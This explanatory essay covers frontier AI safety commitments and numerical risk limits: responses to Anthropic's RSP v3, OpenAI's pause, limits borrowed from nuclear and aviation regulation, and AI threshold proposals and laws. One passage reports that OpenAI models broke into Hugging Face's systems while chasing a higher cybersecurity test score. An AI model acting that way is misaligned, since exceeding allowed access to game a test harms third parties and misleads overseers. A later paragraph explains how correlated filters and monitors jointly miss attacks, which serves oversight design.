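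Karnofsky doesn't rule out a pause by Anthropic alone, but he thinks a pause based on ambiguous evidence would make the company look alarmist and help its competitors raise money and recruit staff. In his view, a company near the front of a race is also better placed to propose that everyone slow down.

Karnofsky believes that some companies close behind the leaders would see a competitor's pause as an opportunity. He doesn't regard the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither compete. Developers in a prisoner's dilemma could gain from an agreement that each would keep only if the others did. But if some companies would rather race than have everyone slow down, a conditional promise won't get them to slow down, and only governments can.

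Williams and Freund were at first rather critical of version 3.0 but came to view it more favourably. They compare three courses Anthropic could have taken. It could have kept its promise and paused, and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise but later used the exception, which would have given it a reason to understate its marginal risk. Or it could have dropped the promise openly and published more about its risks and plans. They prefer the last, partly because they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause. They also value the new Risk Reports, which cover some models Anthropic uses only internally.

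Williams and Freund still have several concerns. Without the promise, Anthropic is more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and other companies may weaken their commitments without publishing more in return. Anthropic also still largely assesses itself. They think a company that considers collective action the central problem should campaign harder for regulation, and that Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on anyone else, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

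The new arrangement doesn't remove the incentive Karnofsky describes, either. A company that wants to release a model no longer has to deny that it has crossed a threshold, but it still has a reason to conclude that industry-wide risk isn't high, because a high rating brings more scrutiny.

Mowshowitz is more critical in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He agrees that Anthropic did better to admit the change early than to break its promise at the last moment. But he argues that people relied on the promise when deciding whether to support or work for the company, and that breaking it makes future agreements between companies and with governments harder to reach. This is a serious objection to an argument about collective action, because developers can coordinate only if they believe each other's promises.

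Mowshowitz also objects that the old exception applied when a competitor had crossed a threshold or was about to, while Anthropic is now prepared to cross one first. Its model would then pose a new danger, and other companies could cite it to justify their own releases. He fears that companies will use careless competitors as an excuse to go ahead however great the risk. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, had said that the company would do as well as its competitors or better if they were all transparently doing the right thing. Mowshowitz replies that "reality does not grade on a curve", though he expects Anthropic to do much better than its least responsible competitor. He has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at a significant cost.

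### OpenAI slows down alone

In February 2026, Karnofsky expected that no frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a document like Anthropic's. Events at OpenAI that summer tested this expectation. In July, its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. In early August, OpenAI found signs that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires it to halt development at that threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards.

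OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the company's latest models intended for release. When OpenAI published this account on August 18, its largest planned training run was still on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety concerns. OpenAI's competitors had made no matching promise, and days earlier Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

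The pause shows that a company can act on a capability threshold without waiting for its competitors. OpenAI reported that the pause delayed its research, and estimated that its new monitoring system used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity it monitored. But OpenAI continued its safety research, giving safety and alignment work priority as it moved projects to more secure systems.

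Two weeks is too short to show whether a company could hold back for a year without losing its influence. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*, Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, said that slowing down voluntarily "worsens your positioning in the race". OpenAI might also have acted differently if a competitor had already released an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, since OpenAI's exception covers Critical as well as High abilities.

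Some people building these models want an agreement that would make the exception unnecessary. Staff at several AI companies signed the petition "Pacing the Frontier", and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes one signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, saying that developers must coordinate a slowdown in order to survive. Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Mandatory rules would stop less careful competitors from gaining an advantage over a careful company, but only if the rules covered those competitors.

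## Absolute risk limits and how they are set and checked

AI developers' safety limits will depend on their least careful competitor unless someone sets them at a fixed level. Other dangerous industries have worked with fixed limits for decades. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a report from the European think tank CFG, found that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk in the nuclear, food, drug and aviation industries. But several of the best-known limits began as comparisons.

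### Limits that began as comparisons

In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted two safety goals for people who live near nuclear plants. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 per cent to a neighbour's risk of accidental death, and the plant should add no more than 0.1 per cent to their risk of fatal cancer. About 5 Americans in 10,000 then died in accidents each year and about 2 in 1,000 died of cancer, so the goals became annual limits of 5 in 10 million for accidental death and 2 in a million for fatal cancer. According to *upper bounds on tolerable risk*, a LessWrong post, nobody has updated the 1980s figures behind these limits. If deaths from other accidents doubled, a limit recalculated as 0.1 per cent of the new rate would also double, while the fixed limit would stay at 5 in 10 million.

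Aviation's limit also comes from old accident records. Under US guidance from 1988, a failure that would prevent an airliner from flying on and landing safely should occur less than once in a billion flight-hours. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) converts this to once in about 114,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Serious accidents had been happening about once in a million flight-hours, and failures in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators decided that new aircraft should do no worse, which gave a limit of one in 10 million for all such failures together. They assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of the limit, or one in a billion. The total permitted risk from these failures is therefore a hundred times higher than the limit for each one.

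Some railway engineers use a rule called minimum endogenous mortality. It is based on the lowest death rate of any age group in developed countries, that of children aged 5 to 15, which is taken to be 2 in 10,000 a year. A new transport system may add at most a twentieth of this, or 1 in 100,000 a year, to anyone's risk of death, because a person is assumed to be exposed to about 20 technical systems at once. Children's death rates have since fallen well below the original figure, but the limit has stayed the same.

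In all three cases the limit was calculated from a baseline, but the rule doesn't refer to that baseline, so the limit stays fixed if the baseline later changes. The limits still depend on judgement, because somebody had to choose the 0.1 per cent, the twentieth and the 100 possible failures.

### The British bands

British law combines fixed limits with a duty to keep improving. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Under a 1949 court ruling, an employer can refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

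The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's safety regulator, later added numerical risk limits to this duty. It normally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, as unacceptable whatever the benefits. It based the limit for workers on roughly the highest risk that people in dangerous jobs ordinarily accepted, so this limit also came from a baseline. It considers a yearly risk below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. Between these limits, employers must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost far too much for what they achieve. Ziosi and colleagues cite the same two figures for the public, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, from Britain's nuclear regulator.

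Suppose a factory exposes each of its 1,000 neighbours to a yearly risk of death of 1 in 100,000. Over 30 years it would kill 0.3 people on average, and a new valve that halved the risk would prevent 0.15 deaths. If an inspector values a prevented death at £2 million, the valve is worth £300,000. If a cost is "grossly disproportionate" when it exceeds three times the benefit, the factory must install the valve unless it costs more than £900,000. Under a simple limit of 1 in 10,000, the factory would already pass and would not have to install the valve, however little it cost.

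### Risk thresholds for AI

Koessler and colleagues explained in 2024 how fixed limits could work for frontier AI. A company, or preferably a regulator, first sets the highest acceptable probability for a harm of a given size. Analysts then model how an AI system could lead to that harm, and work out which abilities would push the risk over the limit and which safeguards would bring it back down. Those abilities become the capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies rely mainly on these thresholds when deciding whether to release a model, because they can test abilities more reliably than they can estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

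The main advantage of choosing the risk limit first is that people can't decide how much risk is acceptable after seeing which answer would let them release their model. It also helps a company spend its safety budget consistently. If two dangers have the same limit and one is already far below it, the company should spend any additional money on the other. A developer can also replace an old safeguard with a better one without rewriting its whole policy, as long as the risk stays below the limit.

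*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* reported in early 2025 that no developer had explicitly set a numerical risk limit. As an example of a suitable limit, it offers "no more than 10% chance per year" that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) says that risk thresholds give the most direct link between risk and its effect on society, but that they are hard to implement at present because reliable estimates are so difficult to produce.

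Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have proposed thresholds for eight kinds of risk, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, deception and discrimination. Their paper, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), recommends a margin of safety in each threshold, so that a developer stops before reaching the intolerable level. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025), also from Berkeley, argues that independent bodies should help choose the thresholds as well as check them, just as food and drug manufacturers are not the sole judges of their own products' safety.

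*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) examined companies' thresholds for cyberattacks. Most relied on undefined words such as "meaningful" and "significant", but a few contained numbers. Magic, a company that develops coding models, set its threshold at a tenfold cut in an expert attacker's costs. An early OpenAI framework counted a model as high-risk if it more than doubled an attacker's productivity, but OpenAI later removed this figure. xAI defined a catastrophic event as one that causes over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. These numbers describe an ability or the size of a harm. A full risk threshold would also need a limit on how likely the harm is allowed to be.

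### Dividing one limit among several developers

Suppose a government accepts at most a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that AI causes an event that kills 1,000 people. That is an average of 0.1 deaths a year. Five developers each have four models in use, and the government gives all 20 models an equal share. If the risks are independent, the limit for each model is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^(1/20) ≈ 0.0001 / 20 = 0.000005

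or 1 in 200,000 a year.

A developer can turn this into a capability threshold. Suppose two groups a year try to use each model to cause such an event. The model may then raise the chance that an attempt succeeds by at most 1 in 400,000. If safeguards stop 99 per cent of attempts from getting any help, the limit allows a model that would raise the chance by up to 1 in 4,000 without them. If the safeguards stop only 90 per cent, the figure falls to 1 in 40,000. The developer then has to find out which test results correspond to an increase of that size.

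The limit for each model depends on how many models there are. If the number grows from 20 to 40 and nobody revises the shares, the permitted total doubles to 1 in 5,000. Risk can therefore also accumulate under a fixed limit if the limit applies to each model and not to the total. Equal shares also let a developer double its allowance by splitting one model into two, and they give a chatbot with a thousand users the same allowance as one with a billion. Giving each model a share in proportion to its number of users would avoid both problems, but a rarely used model could still be the most dangerous one.

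Adding up the risks can also make the limits stricter than necessary. If only two groups in total attempt such an attack each year, and all 20 models would help them equally, the total risk is 1 in 200,000, a twentieth of what the government was willing to accept. A regulator therefore needs to know whether more models lead to more attacks or just give the same attackers more choice.

### What testing can confirm

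Testing alone can't confirm that a system meets limits this low. By the 3/n rule used earlier for driverless cars, a developer would need 600,000 years of use without a catastrophe to show with 95 per cent confidence that one model met a limit of 1 in 200,000 a year. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a thousand years without a particular kind of failure to show that it met aviation's limit for that failure.

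Aircraft engineers get around this by testing each part and calculating how often the whole system will fail. If a control system fails once in 100,000 hours and an independent backup fails equally often, both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, which is well within the limit. But suppose one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables both, such as a shared software error. Both then fail about once in 10 million hours, a hundred times more often than the limit allows. The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that the two systems fail independently, which ordinary testing of each part doesn't check.

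AI safeguards often share weaknesses. If a filter misses one dangerous request in 1,000 and a separate monitor also misses one in 1,000, together they would miss one in a million if their failures were independent. But if the monitor is a language model similar to the filter and misses 5 per cent of the requests that get past it, the combined rate is one in 20,000. Attackers make this worse by looking for requests that defeat both safeguards and then repeating them, a problem that designers of aircraft wings don't face.

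Capability thresholds need less testing because the probabilities are higher. In the earlier example, the developer had to show that its model raised the chance of success by less than 1 in 4,000. If people had almost no chance without the model, 12,000 attempts with it, all failing, would be enough. A company can run that many simulated cyberattacks, but it can't organise 12,000 laboratory trials that each take months. Simulated attempts are evidence about real ones only if the simulation is realistic.

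Any calculation also deserves only limited confidence. Suppose engineers calculate a risk of 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they have made a serious mistake, in which case the true risk is 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then about 1 in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake. Calculating the original risk more precisely would hardly change this figure, but an independent check of the method might.

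### Expert estimates and Bayesian networks

When tests can't settle the question, assessors ask experts. Jackson and colleagues propose combining the experts' opinions with other evidence in a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which variables influence which others. In a network for phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords), the variables might include how convincing AI-written messages are, how skilled the attacker is and how many messages the filters catch. Each possible state of a variable has a probability that depends on the variables pointing to it. When new evidence changes one probability, a program recalculates the others.

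One way to combine opinion and data is to treat expert opinion as a certain number of observations. Suppose experts think that 10 per cent of AI-written phishing messages succeed, and the assessors give this opinion the weight of 20 observations. In a trial, 40 of 200 messages succeed. The new estimate is (2 + 40) / (20 + 200), or about 19 per cent. If the assessors had given the opinion the weight of 2,000 observations, the new estimate would be about 11 per cent. The difference between the two estimates comes entirely from how much the assessors trust the experts.

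A network makes such choices visible, so a critic can change one and see how the estimate changes. It can also show which uncertainty matters most, and so which test is worth paying for. But Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that there may not be enough data to fill a complex network, and that experts often disagree about threats that haven't yet materialised. Reports from security companies may exaggerate the dangers that those companies sell protection against. There is also no record of intolerable AI disasters to check the final estimate against. The paper proposes a method but doesn't set a single limit, because society has to decide what is intolerable and statistics can't settle that.

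The largest attempt so far, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), shows how wide the ranges are. It models nine kinds of cyberattack using the method described earlier, estimating the risk first without AI and then with it. It estimates the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage a successful attack causes.

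The researchers approached 43 human experts, nine of whom gave estimates for one of the attacks, ransomware against a small company. Each expert made 50 estimates with ranges, discussed them with the others and then revised them. This was too slow to repeat for every attack, so the researchers also used a language model to play five imaginary experts. Its probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. These gaps multiplied, so the human experts' estimate of how much AI increased the total risk could be more than ten times the language model's.

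In two of the nine scenarios, the model-generated estimates implied that AI available in 2025 made attacks less harmful. This was partly because the language model gave narrower ranges than those in the original estimates. For example, if an attack has a 90 per cent chance of causing $1 million of damage and a 10 per cent chance of causing $100 million, the average damage is $10.9 million. An estimator who leaves out the $100 million outcome would put the average at $1 million, about 90 per cent lower, with no reason to think that attacks have become milder. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, which they published to help experts identify their disagreements.

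Wide ranges are hard to avoid when several uncertain factors are multiplied. If each of five independent factors could be three times too high or too low, the product could easily be about 12 times too high or too low, and in the worst case 243 times.

Suppose the estimated risk from a model ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 a year, and the limit is 1 in 200,000. The lowest estimate is within the limit, but the highest is 20 times the limit. If assessors think that 1 in a million, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 are equally likely, the overall probability is the average of the three, about 1 in 27,000, which is over seven times the limit. Nearly all of that comes from the highest estimate, so a developer that reports only its middle estimate will understate the risk.

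### A proposed limit for cyberattacks

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to produce a common minimum standard for developers. For each kind of attack, they estimated the expected yearly damage with and without AI by multiplying the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the damage per success. They then compared the difference with a reference value of $1 billion a year.

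The paper estimates that giving the public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in cybercrime damage. Keeping the added damage below $1 billion a year would require access controls and other safeguards that reduce attackers' effective use of the model to about 1.5 per cent of what it would be with public access.

The calculation starts from an estimate that cybercrime without AI costs the world $500 billion a year, but the plausible range is $100 billion to $1 trillion. The added damage would then be between about $14 billion and $136 billion, even if every other assumption were right. The result for public access stays above $1 billion throughout, but many of the other figures are the researchers' guesses. They also left out AI's help to defenders. If defenders used AI to cancel out all the extra damage from scams and common malware,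 about $18 billion would remain.

The $1 billion reference value comes from state laws in which it refers to the damage from a single incident. Anterola and colleagues apply it to a year's total damage, most of which comes from small crimes. They say they use it only as an order of magnitude, but a limit meant for one disaster isn't obviously right for such a total.

Their proposed trigger for stronger safeguards is completing a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, with a fixed amount of computing, at a rate distinguishable from zero. It doesn't depend on these dollar figures. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. OpenAI's own threshold had already required safeguards for GPT-5.5, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold to apply to Mythos Preview. A common trigger would have given both companies the same duty.

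Ten attempts give only a rough idea of a model's ability. Two successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 3 to 56 per cent, and zero successes are consistent with a rate as high as 26 per cent. The statistical rule requires the lower end of the confidence interval to be above zero, so a single success is enough to meet it. A model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time has a 40 per cent chance of reaching the trigger in 10 attempts and a 99 per cent chance in 100. A developer that wants to avoid the trigger would therefore prefer fewer attempts, which is why the number has to be fixed in advance.

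Anterola and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to support any numerical limit for biological weapons. They proposed a relative standard for automated AI research, which is to watch for a model that breaks the existing trend in AI progress.

### Is the number arbitrary?

Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues argued in *Acceptable Risk* (1981) that no level of risk is acceptable in itself. People choose among options that each have risks, costs and benefits, and they accept whatever risk comes with the option they choose. A one-in-a-million chance of death may be acceptable in a vaccine against a deadly disease but not in a toy, if a safer toy is just as much fun. On this view, whether a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year is acceptable for AI depends on its benefits and the alternatives.

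This is a good reason not to copy aviation's number, but a weaker reason to have no number at all. A regulator can compare the options, consult the public and write down the result as a limit, so that nobody has to repeat the comparison while a finished model is waiting for release. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is arbitrary in that 52 would do almost as well, but drivers know in advance what counts as speeding. The regulator should still review the limit when the options change, preferably on dates set in advance rather than whenever a developer is about to exceed it.

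Experts seem to accept this only in part. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts in 2024 to rate their agreement with a list of statements from −2 to 2. They mildly supported making thresholds at least roughly numerical (0.62 on average), though about a third were neutral. They agreed much more strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56). They rejected leaving the choice of thresholds to AI companies alone (−1.43) and, less firmly, to governments alone (−0.42), and favoured panels that also include researchers, civil society and the people affected (1.08).

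### Better than the alternative, but over the limit

A fixed limit can also keep out a system that is dangerous but safer than the one it would replace. A regulator could instead issue a temporary permit, on condition that the operator reduces deaths each year. This saves lives immediately and keeps the limit as the goal. Temporary permits could become permanent, so the permit needs an end date, and the regulator needs a realistic fallback if the operator hasn't met the limit by then.

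The problem is less common with frontier models than with cars or medical devices. A driverless taxi's crashes replace those a human driver would have had, whereas a new chatbot that helps criminals break into computers usually adds to the existing danger. But the same exception should apply where a model does replace something worse, for example by finding and closing security flaws that attackers are already using.

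### Who says that the limit has been crossed?

The more a limit burdens a developer, the more reason the developer has to conclude that it is still below the limit. Karnofsky gave this as a reason for Anthropic's retreat from its earlier promise. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues shared the concern, agreeing second most strongly (1.54) that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set.

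Wide ranges make this temptation worse, because a developer can choose a convenient estimate without lying. A regulator could require the developer to use the upper end of the range. In the earlier example, a model with estimates from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 would then fail a limit of 1 in 200,000, and the developer could pass only by reducing the risk or finding evidence that rules out the higher estimates. The developer would bear the financial cost of the uncertainty, instead of the public bearing the risk. However, some safe models would be delayed or blocked because the evidence is slow or impossible to get. Outside assessors would also help, as long as the developer can't choose them or withhold what they need.

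Relative standards create the same temptation, since a developer can also choose a convenient baseline. But a fixed limit can require a company to stop while all its competitors continue, so the company can lose much more by answering honestly.

### When only some developers obey

The five developers who share a total limit of 1 in 10,000 a year may each contribute 1 in 50,000. If four stay within their shares and the fifth has a risk of 1 in 1,000, the total is about 11 times the limit. If the other four also let their risks rise to 1 in 1,000, the total would be about 50 times the limit. Their restraint therefore still removes nearly four fifths of the risk, provided that the five risks add up. If criminals can switch to the fifth developer's model, restraint achieves much less.

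A fixed limit therefore can't guarantee a safe level of total risk without enforcement, but the other four developers' obligations stay the same even if the fifth is careless. The limit also makes the fifth developer's violation easy to describe.

### What current rules require

Existing laws on frontier AI define how severe a harm must be to count as catastrophic, but mostly let developers decide what probability of such harm is acceptable.

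| Rule | What it fixes | What it leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage | Thresholds for dangerous abilities, and how to assess and reduce the risk |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same level of harm | Much the same choices |
| EU code of practice | The developer must define measurable levels of risk, justify them, allow a safety margin, and not proceed if the risk is unacceptable | Where the acceptable level lies |

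Anterola and colleagues point out that California penalises a developer for breaking its own framework rather than a shared standard. A company with a strict framework therefore takes on more legal risk than one with a vague framework. The EU code goes further by requiring developers to decide in advance what they would find unacceptable and to act on that decision. The AI Office can question their reasons, but the code gives it no number to compare their decisions with.

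Members of the US Congress proposed stronger rules in late 2026, but none had become law by early December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three of these proposals, all of which would create a federal regulator with the power to block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow the government to limit how fast capabilities grow. A regulator that can refuse approval still has to choose a criterion. It could compare a new model with those already on the market or hold it to a fixed limit.

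For now, the standard that stops a release is usually the company's own. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release the following month. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Giving up a planned release of a finished model is stronger evidence of commitment than a written policy. But OpenAI also wrote the standard, ran the tests and judged the results, and it can change the standard before the next model is ready.
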